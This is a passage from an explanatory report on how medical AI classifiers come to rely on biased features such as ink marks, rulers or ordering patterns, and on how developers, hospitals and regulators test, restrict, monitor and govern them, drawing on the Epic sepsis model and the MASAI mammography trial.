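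For features such as age, the loss may be unavoidable. Reimers and colleagues assume that the biased feature has no link with the label outside the training data, and they say their method doesn't fit cases where the two are linked, as they are for age. A network that satisfied their condition would have to give the same range of scores to young and old patients with the same diagnosis, so it would lose whatever information age adds. A developer who wants only to correct an exaggerated effect of age would do better to collect data from patients whose ages are more representative.

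### Evidence that a reliance is gone

A developer who claims to have removed a classifier's reliance on patches should be able to show several things about the version that hospitals will use:

- **Adding or removing a patch barely changes the score.** The developer should test this on melanomas as well as benign lesions, and with patches unlike those used in retraining. If a patch changes the decision for none of 300 representative melanomas, the true rate is probably below 1%.
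- **Accuracy holds when the link disappears or reverses.** The ordinary chest X-ray network had an AUC of 0.79 without the link, and only the reversed test exposed how heavily it relied on sex.
- **Accuracy has not fallen on images without patches.** A network that ignores everything would pass the first test perfectly.
- **No substitute has taken over.** The developer should repeat the search for other shortcuts after retraining, starting with features that tend to accompany patches, such as the source of the image and the patient's age.

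It would also help to show that no program can detect the patch from the values the classifier uses for its diagnosis. A failed attempt doesn't prove this, because a more powerful program might succeed. A hospital also shouldn't reject a classifier just because an attempt succeeds, if adding or removing patches doesn't change the classifier's scores.

For sex or age, the developer has to compare different patients instead of using the first test, and those patients will also differ in other ways. The evidence can then support the claim that the scores depend much less on sex than before, but rarely that they don't depend on it at all.

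## What accuracy tests can show

A developer who can't remove a classifier's reliance on a biased feature may argue that the classifier is accurate enough to deploy anyway. A high test score can outweigh a finding of bias, but only if the test included enough patients in whom the feature appears without the disease or the disease without the feature.

The classifier that relies on drawn scales shows how much the choice of test matters. It flags 95% of melanomas with a scale and 70% of those without, and 60% of the melanomas in its archive have a scale. Suppose a clinic where nobody draws scales is considering it. The developer could offer results from a held-out sample (a random share of the archive kept out of training), an external validation or a stratified test. The clinic could also try silent running, recording the classifier's outputs on its own patients without showing them to staff.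 In a randomised trial, chance would decide which patients' doctors see the outputs.

| Test | Result | What the clinic still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sample | Sensitivity of 85% | That sensitivity will be lower in the clinic |
| External validation where staff draw scales equally often | Sensitivity of 85% | That sensitivity will be lower in the clinic |
| External validation where nobody draws scales | Sensitivity of 70% | Why it fell |
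| Stratified test | Sensitivity of 95% with a scale, 70% without | Whether features that nobody recorded also matter |
| Silent running in the clinic | Sensitivity of 70% | Why it fell, and how doctors would use the outputs |
| Randomised trial in the clinic | Difference in patients' outcomes | Why they differ, and whether they would differ elsewhere |

### The same archive or a new hospital

Testing on held-out images can reveal that a network has memorised its training images, because such a network does badly on images it hasn't seen. If the held-out images come from the same archive as the training images, as the ISIC archive's test images do, testing can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout the archive. Nor can it reveal a systematic mistake in the labels, because the held-out images have the same mistake.

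External validation changes the patients, the equipment and the habits of the staff at once, so it can catch failures that nobody predicted. It can also identify a poor product without anyone knowing which features the product uses. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, reports on a comparison of seven manufacturers' software for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Part of that range may come from the thresholds the manufacturers chose, but a hospital would still want to know that a product missed about four in five cancers.

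As DeGrave and colleagues warned, external validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. This happened with a program that reads medical records instead of images.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps the records of about half of American patients, released a logistic regression that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

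Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model in its documents. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, so the model missed about 1,700 cases and raised false alarms in about 6,100 other stays.

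Epic and the researchers measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A developer can therefore correctly measure how well a tool predicts an outcome that isn't the one doctors care about.

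A later study at the same hospital found signs of a shortcut. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers took the scores that the model had already produced for 77,000 patients in routine use. They calculated the AUC three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
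| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and the researchers think the model was responding to these signs of suspicion. Some of the drop may instead be because sepsis becomes easier to recognise as it gets worse. Either way, the model was hardly better than chance when a warning would have helped most.

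The AUC of 0.87 also came from a hospital outside Epic's development work, so an external validation that included each patient's whole stay would have made the model look good. Doctors in every hospital order tests when they suspect sepsis, so a model relying on this shortcut would probably have passed the same validation almost anywhere. The researchers exposed the shortcut by excluding scores from after the point when a doctor needs them.

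The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital would therefore have been weak evidence that the model would perform well at another.

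Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems while the first version ran silently in the background. The second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

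Wong and colleagues also repeated the Michigan check. When they included only scores from before a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another test for sepsis), the new version's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Its inputs still include medicines and procedures, which could reveal what doctors suspect. A rule against all such inputs might have excluded the new version, but this test shows that most of its ability to rank patients doesn't depend on those orders. In this case the test result outweighs the concern about the inputs, because the test left out the period when they could have helped.

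The test had weaknesses. The new version was already sending alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. This could make the model look more accurate than it is, but sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases, because the model can't give a dependable score in the first hour without a blood count.

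By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

### The size of a stratified test

The Michigan researchers separated early scores from late ones. For a skin or X-ray classifier, the equivalent is to separate patients with the biased feature from patients without it and report the errors in each group. The overall sensitivity can't replace this, because a small group hardly affects it. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a subgroup could have:

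$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S_{\text{overall}}}{x}$$

Here $x$ is the subgroup's share of the patients. Strictly, it should be the subgroup's share of the diseased patients, since only they affect sensitivity. The formula describes the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to the subgroup. In studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a product that reads chest X-rays, the average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of the patients. The sensitivity for women could therefore have been as low as 66%, though Walston and colleagues don't claim that it was.

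The worst case is much worse for a rarer feature. If rulers appear beside a tenth of melanomas, a classifier could miss all of those melanomas and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%.

A stratified test rules this out only if each group, or stratum, contains enough diseased patients. To measure a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $h$ with 95% confidence, the number needed is approximately:

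$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} = 138.3$$

A developer needs 139 diseased patients in each stratum to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points. In their supplement, Walston and colleagues calculate that 139 diseased patients in each group would also give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if the sensitivity is 95% in one and 85% in the other. By their formula, if the sensitivities were 92.5% and 87.5%, the same chance of detection would require about 560 diseased patients in each group.

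At a prevalence of 2%, a developer has to test about 6,950 patients (139/0.02) to find 139 with the disease. If the feature occurs in one patient in ten, the developer has to test about 69,500 people to get 6,950 who have it. For two unrelated features that each occur in one patient in ten, the number rises to about 695,000, because only one patient in a hundred has both. Specificity is much easier to measure, because a group of 6,950 includes 6,811 healthy people, enough to estimate a specificity near 80% to within one percentage point.

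These totals assume that the feature is equally common in diseased and healthy patients, but biased features often are not. If dermatologists draw scales beside 60% of melanomas, the scarcer group is the 40% without scales. To get 139 of those, the developer needs about 350 melanomas, which means testing about 17,400 patients. Even an enormous sample from the ISIC archive would not be enough to test for coloured patches, because Nauta and colleagues found no melanoma with a patch there.

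A developer can reduce the work of testing by collecting images of known melanomas. To measure sensitivity, 139 melanomas photographed with rulers and 139 without would be enough. But melanomas from a hospital's records may be more advanced than those a classifier would be used on in a clinic, and collecting cases this way could introduce another biased feature.

To test the effect of an object such as a ruler, a clinic could photograph each melanoma with and without it. The developer would usually need fewer cases than in a comparison between different patients, whose other differences could hide the ruler's effect.

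A stratified test should apply the same threshold to every stratum and report sensitivity and specificity for each. The AUC within a stratum isn't enough, because it can hide reliance on the feature, as it might have done with MedCLIP and chest drains. A stratified test also can't reveal reliance on a feature that nobody recorded.

### What published studies of radiology products report

Walston and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of AI products sold for radiology and found 545, covering 252 products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 (14% of the 545) also gave the product's performance in each group. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, so the other 200 had no such study. More than half of the 252 products had only one study of any kind.

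Race was the least reported characteristic, and only eight studies gave both the numbers and the performance for each racial group. Recent studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by group. Studies paid for by manufacturers reported it about as often as others, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there could be a large difference in either direction.

Some of the studies that did separate patients were probably too small. Walston and colleagues looked at 21 sets of chest X-rays used to test tuberculosis products and judged that 14 had too few patients to compare men with women. In nearly all of these sets, at least a tenth of the patients had tuberculosis. Where only 2% of patients have tuberculosis, a developer would need at least five times as many patients.

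The review may make the situation look worse than it is. One person designed and conducted it, and manufacturers may have given regulators unpublished results. The review also covered only demographic groups, so it would not have counted a study that separated patients by scanner or by whether they had a chest drain.

In Japan, reporting by scanner was also rare. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, and only three (15%) gave them by scanner manufacturer. One of the three, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer.

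Large stratified tests are possible, though. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used 275,900 mammograms (breast X-rays) to simulate replacing one of the two people who read each mammogram with AI. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin set in advance, for every scanner manufacturer and site. On one manufacturer's machines, for example, sensitivity was 87.5% with the AI and 88.8% without it, while false alarms fell. The simulation used radiologists' past opinions, so it can't show how they would have reacted to the AI.

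### Silent running

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model on new patients in the place where it will be used, without affecting their care. For a skin classifier, silent evaluation has an advantage over an audit after installation because doctors don't see the scores. They biopsy the same moles as before, including some that the classifier would have cleared, so the clinic learns about some of the melanomas that the classifier would have missed.

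Silent running also doesn't require anyone to guess which feature will cause trouble. *The silent trial* describes a classifier that looks for blocked kidneys in babies. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running. The investigators found that the babies' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

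A silent run can also reveal problems in a classifier that has already passed a large external test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service. The system detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both figures are probably low because the study followed women for 39 months, so it could include cancers that were hard or impossible to see at screening. When the investigators then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift that required a new threshold.

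Those 12 sites supplied 9,266 cases. At the detection rates in the first part of the study, about 70 to 90 of them would have cancers that screening could find. That is enough to notice a shift in scores, but too few to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points even in one stratum. Silent running also can't quickly reveal cancers that both the radiologist and the AI miss, since these may not be diagnosed for years.

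Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that investigators differ widely in how they run these trials and what they measure. A hospital that measures only overall AUC could miss the same shortcuts that external validation misses.

Silent running, in which the classifier scores patients but doctors don't see the scores, can't show what doctors would do with them. Learning how the classifier affects patients requires letting doctors use it.

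### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for judging classifiers by their results comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them detect cancers. The system was Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

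The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Counting them is a demanding test, because it includes cancers that the radiologists and the AI both missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

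| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction, since its results are also compatible with no difference or a modest increase.

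The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Together, these results strongly support using the system in screening programmes like the one in the trial.

The trial's results also support the view that hospitals can judge an opaque classifier by what happens to patients. If Transpara relied on a shortcut, the results already include any harm it did to the women in the trial. But radiologists still read the mammograms and may have corrected some of its mistakes, so the trial measured how well people and software worked together. It shows that patients can do well with an opaque classifier, but it wasn't designed to test a known biased feature, so it doesn't show that a known shortcut is harmless.

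Even a trial of this size can show little about small groups of women. The reported rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If a feature occurred in a tenth of the women, we would expect only about eight or nine interval cancers among them in each arm of the trial. If the AI doubled the rate for those women, the difference could still easily look like chance.

### Other hospitals, scanners and years

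The MASAI trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and experienced radiologists, and it collected no data on race or ethnicity. Its investigators acknowledge these limits, according to ecancer. A radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) questions whether the result applies in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and wants similar trials with single readers.

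Trials also leave out some of the patients that hospitals treat. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a researcher named Ordóñez says that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients and nearly all excluded children. His group, MIT Critical Data, proposes post-market trials of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with subgroup analyses planned in advance. These would be a big improvement on current practice, but at a prevalence of 2%, 2,000 patients include about 40 with the disease. Only about four of those would have a feature that occurs in one patient in ten, so a developer would still need a separate stratified test.

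Knowing which biased feature a classifier uses can help a hospital decide whether a trial's result applies to it. Without that knowledge, any difference between the trial and the hospital might matter. If the classifier is known to use drawn scales, for example, the hospital can check whether its staff draw them as often as the trial's staff did. A stratified test helps more, because good results both with and without scales would apply even if the hospital's staff draw them more or less often.

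A hospital may also need its own threshold. Michigan and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had both adjusted the second version of Epic's model to their own patients, but to detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Epic told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that it advises customers to validate such models locally.

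Results also become outdated as software changes. The final MASAI results appeared in January 2026, more than four years after the trial began. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that manufacturers regularly update the mammography products that regulators have cleared. An update can remove a shortcut or introduce a new one, and nobody can run a four-year trial for each version. A manufacturer could instead run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, compare their errors in each stratum, and then run the new version silently in several hospitals. If the new version did at least as well in every stratum, the trial of the old version would still be reasonable evidence for using the new one, provided radiologists saw its results in the same form and used them in the same way.

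## From a finding of bias to a decision: release, restrict or refuse

Once tests have confirmed that a skin classifier uses ink marks, the maker, the hospital and the regulator each have to decide what to do with it. The maker can retrain it or offer it for a narrower purpose. A hospital can decline to install it, or install it with rules about how staff take the photographs. A regulator can refuse to authorise it or authorise it only for some patients. Each has different evidence, since the maker knows the training data and the hospital knows when its nurses mark patients' skin.

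Some academic hospitals build their own classifiers, which they can deploy without outside approval. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for these models rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

### What supports each decision

| Decision | Evidence that would support it |
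|---|---|
| Refuse | The classifier does worse than existing care for the patients who need it, and nobody can control the feature |
| Retrain before release | The developer has images in which the feature and the disease occur separately, and patients have adequate care in the meantime |
| Narrow the intended use | A stratified test gives good results for a group that staff can recognise |
| Release with conditions | Staff can control the feature when they take the picture, and somebody will notice if they stop |
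| Withdraw | Errors in clinics pass a limit that the maker set before release |

The choice depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is and on what care patients would get without the classifier. In a clinic where nobody draws scales, the classifier that relies on them has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have melanoma, it finds 14 of the melanomas and raises 196 false alarms. If nobody else would examine these patients, the clinic performs 14 needless biopsies for each melanoma it finds.

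Now suppose the clinic has a dermatologist who finds 17 of the 20 melanomas and biopsies 98 healthy patients. If the clinic also biopsies every mole that the classifier flags, it might find 70% of the three she missed, or 2.1 on average. It would also do about 176 more needless biopsies, or 84 for each extra melanoma found. The real figure is probably higher, because a melanoma that a dermatologist misses is likely to be hard for the classifier to detect too. A health service that would accept up to 50 needless biopsies to find one melanoma should therefore use this classifier where there is no dermatologist, but not alongside one.

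Retraining before release makes most sense when the wait is short or patients have other care. In the clinic without a dermatologist, delaying release by a year would leave 14 more melanomas undetected for every 1,000 people the classifier would have examined. If retraining raised sensitivity to 85%, the new version would find three more melanomas per 1,000 people than the current one, so the clinic would need almost five years to make up for the delay. The maker could avoid this loss by releasing the classifier with conditions and retraining it while it is in use.

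American rules allow for this if the maker plans ahead. The FDA judges a device at one point in time and generally wants a new application when the device changes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the maker includes a plan for future changes in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A maker that knows about the ink could include retraining on unmarked photographs in such a plan.

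Narrowing a classifier's intended use works when it serves the remaining patients well and they need it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit, notes that poor performance in a subgroup may make a device unsafe for that group, which may limit its intended use. For example, a classifier that learned from an archive of children's moles to give youth too much weight could be sold for use on adults only.

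Restricting use doesn't work for the pneumothorax network that did best on patients with chest drains. If it were used only on those patients, it would test well but be useless, because their doctors have already found the collapsed lung. A hospital that wants to find missed cases should refuse the network until the maker has retrained it.

### Controlling the feature when the picture is taken

A clinic can keep ink out of its photographs by taking them before anyone marks the mole. The classifier still relies on ink, but the feature now has the same value for every patient, so ink can no longer raise one patient's score above another's.

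A clinic that adopts this rule without changing the threshold may miss more cancers. In the earlier example, the network divided the odds of malignancy by four when the photograph showed no ink, so a lesion with a true risk of 29% scored 9% and fell below the 20% threshold. If every photograph is now unmarked, the network will understate the risk of every lesion in this way.

The clinic can compensate by dividing the threshold's odds by four as well:

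$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \div 4 = 0.0625, \quad \text{which is a score of about } 6\%$$

The lesion that scores 9% is now above the threshold. The correction is exact only if the absence of ink lowers the odds the classifier gives every lesion by the same factor, so the maker should set the threshold by testing on unmarked photographs rather than by calculating it.

Drawn scales, stickers and rulers are as easy to control as ink. A hospital could in principle scan all its patients on one machine, but few could do without their other machines. Clinicians cannot remove a chest drain just to take a better X-ray, or change a patient's age.

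ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks a safer design as the best way to control a risk, followed by a protective measure in the device and, last, a warning to the user. For a classifier that relies on ink in photographs, these would be retraining, software that rejects photographs with ink in them, and a line in the manual, which costs the least and is the easiest to ignore.

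### Assurance cases and audits

A maker that releases a classifier with a known shortcut needs to explain why patients will be safe anyway. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

Researchers at the University of York adapted the idea to machine learning in a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and the developer writes part of the argument at each:

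1. Scope: where doctors will use the classifier, and what happens to a patient if it is wrong.
2. Safety requirements: how accurate it must be, and which changes in the image it must withstand. For example, adding ink must not change more than 1% of decisions.
3. Data: whether the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A count of ink marks by diagnosis belongs here.
4. Training: why the developer chose this network and this way of training it.
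5. Verification: tests of each requirement on images that the developer didn't use in training.
6. Deployment: whether the requirements still hold once the classifier is part of a working clinic.

The six stages make a shortcut hard to overlook if someone has written a requirement about it. But a developer who hasn't considered that a classifier might rely on ink won't write that requirement, and can complete every stage without mentioning ink.

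The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues proposed in a 2022 paper of that name, starts from failures instead. The auditors trace how the classifier fits into a patient's care and list the ways it could go wrong. They rank these failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to notice they are, using an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. A melanoma missed because its photograph lacked ink would rank as severe and hard to notice. The auditors then look for patterns in the classifier's errors, compare subgroups, and alter images to provoke mistakes. Liu and colleagues think makers and hospitals should share responsibility for the audit.

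Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The network had outperformed radiologists, but the auditors found that it made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, and that the developers' chosen threshold behaved differently at another hospital. The auditors worked backwards from the errors, so they didn't have to suspect Paget's disease in advance. Such an audit therefore complements AMLAS, and its findings can become new requirements.

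People can also take false comfort from written arguments. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review concluded that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company with a classifier to sell could make the same mistake, so a hospital should have someone outside the company look for flaws in the argument.

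### A worked case for a classifier that uses ink

Suppose a maker wants to sell the classifier to clinics where family doctors photograph moles and decide whom to refer. The main claim is that the classifier is safe enough to help with referrals if staff photograph each mole before marking it. Four smaller claims support it. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Condition of use | Trigger for withdrawal |
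|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 85% of melanomas in unmarked photographs | It flagged 410 of 450 at five hospitals that supplied no training data (91%; 95% confidence interval 88% to 93%) | Melanomas at hospitals may be more advanced than those in clinics | Use the threshold set on unmarked photographs | 16 or more misses among 100 melanomas |
| Very few photographs contain ink | Ink appeared in 50 of 5,000 photographs in a pilot (1%) | Staff may have taken more care during the pilot | Photograph first and mark afterwards; the software rejects visible ink | Ink in 6 or more of 200 photographs, twice running, ends use at that clinic |
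| No other known artefact changes many decisions | Adding or erasing rulers and coloured patches changed no decision on 300 melanomas | Traces of the camera, and features nobody has named | Use only tested cameras; run the classifier silently on any new one | Any new shortcut that takes sensitivity below 85% |
| A wrong "clear" result rarely stops a referral | Doctors still referred 46 of 50 melanomas that had worried them and that the classifier had cleared | Doctors may behave differently when they are busy | A clear result never cancels a referral the doctor would have made | Two melanomas in a year for which the notes show that this happened |

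Under this argument, the classifier still relies on ink, but the clinic tries to keep ink out of the pictures. If ink slipped past the software, a mole whose appearance gave no evidence either way would score about 7.5%, above the 6% threshold. The clinic would refer that patient needlessly, but stray ink would not lead it to make the more dangerous mistake of clearing a melanoma.

The evidence about sensitivity is the weakest part. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the 450 melanomas were larger and more obvious than those a family doctor sees. Before signing, a hospital worried about this could ask the maker to report sensitivity separately for thin, early melanomas.

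The limit of 16 misses is a compromise. If the true sensitivity is still 91%, the classifier will miss 16 or more of 100 melanomas only about 2% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it will miss that many about 87% of the time, and if it has fallen to 75%, about 99% of the time. A lower limit would detect a problem more reliably, but would also take good classifiers away from patients more often. The maker should choose the limit before release, so that it can't adjust the limit to excuse poor results.

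### Monitoring after release

Counting photographs with ink is much faster than counting missed cancers. If the share of photographs with ink rises from 1% to 5% at a clinic, a check of 200 photographs will find six or more with ink about 94% of the time. Finding 100 melanomas at a prevalence of 2% takes about 5,000 patients, each followed long enough to learn whether they had the disease. So a clinic should count photographs with ink every month and treat a rise as a warning, even if nobody has yet missed a cancer.

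A maker also needs to know the classifier's error rates on photographs with and without ink, because a software update may change them. In the worked case, the software rejects photographs with ink, so nobody would learn how the classifier scores them. The maker can still run the classifier on the rejected photographs without showing users the results, then compare those results with later diagnoses.

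Clinics also confirm diagnoses unevenly, which is a harder problem. Suppose clinics examine 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have melanoma, and the classifier flags 182 of the 200. Doctors biopsy the flagged patients, and six of the 18 it missed are diagnosed within a year after returning with a growing mole. Counting only confirmed melanomas would give a sensitivity of 182/188, or 97%, when the real figure is 182/200, or 91%.

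One remedy is to have dermatologists check some of the patients whom the classifier cleared. Each missed melanoma they find then stands for others in patients they didn't check:

$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + \sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of melanomas the classifier flagged, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that a clinic would pick patient $i$, whose melanoma the classifier missed, for a check. With a specificity of 80%, the classifier clears 7,858 of the 10,000 patients. The clinics could check everyone in the highest-scoring tenth of this group and a random tenth of the rest.

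If they found 12 melanomas among the high scorers and one among the rest, the one would count as ten, and the estimate would be 182/(182 + 12 + 10), or 89%. If they found none among the rest, which would happen about half the time, the estimate would be 94%. Both estimates are closer to the truth than 97%, but the clinics would have to arrange nearly 1,500 extra examinations, and a region with few dermatologists couldn't manage that many.

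Cancer registries offer a cheaper but slower check. A clinic can send a registry the names of everyone the classifier cleared and ask who was later diagnosed with melanoma. Recent patients will look safer than they are, because their missed cancers have had less time to be diagnosed. If 40% of missed melanomas are diagnosed within a year, six diagnosed in that time suggest about 15 in all. The clinic should therefore compare groups of patients with the same length of follow-up. The registry will never record some misses, because the patient moves abroad or dies of something else, and some of the melanomas it does record will have started after the photograph was taken.

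The FDA points out that users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when different professionals see the patient later. This applies well to skin cancer, where a family doctor who trusted an all-clear may never hear that a hospital removed the same mole two years later.

These delays limit how much monitoring can make up for weak testing before release. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards for devices built on generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Makers of ordinary classifiers might want a similar arrangement, which would be much more suitable when the likely errors are false alarms than when they are missed melanomas.

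### Whether doctors catch the mistakes

Makers often argue that a doctor makes the final decision and will correct the classifier. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients struggling to breathe, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians also saw predictions from a deliberately biased model that tended, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over and heart failure in anyone with obesity.

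Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model came with an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and this small improvement could have been due to chance.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

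Both experiments took place away from patients, and the participants faced no consequences for agreeing with the computer. The computer's predictions were also wrong more often than a good product's would be. In the MASAI trial, where the software was usually right, radiologists who used it found more cancers than those who did not. But the experiments are still relevant to shortcuts, which make a classifier wrong in a consistent way about certain patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, since a score that is too low because of missing ink looks like any other low score.

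For many imaging devices, the FDA recommends reader studies, in which doctors make diagnoses with and without the device. A reader study can show whether doctors catch a shortcut's errors only if it includes cases in which the shortcut misleads the classifier. A maker with 450 unmarked melanomas should include many of the 40 that its classifier missed. A clinic can also ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the score. This won't prevent every mistake, but the records will show how often doctors dropped a referral after a negative result.

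### What the rules require

In the United States, the most relevant document is the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which raises concerns about bias similar to those in research on the ISIC archive. The FDA warns that a model can learn a confounder if all the diseased cases come from one instrument, or if the pictures of melanomas include a ruler. It adds that such a link is particularly hard to spot when the validation data contain it too. It recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

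The agency also recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, clinical site, equipment such as the brand of camera, and other relevant confounders. Ink would count as a confounder only if the maker had identified it. Unless the maker claims something specific about a subgroup, that subgroup needs only a "reasonable" number of patients, which may be too few to establish a difference statistically. This standard is much weaker than requiring 139 diseased patients with the feature and 139 without.

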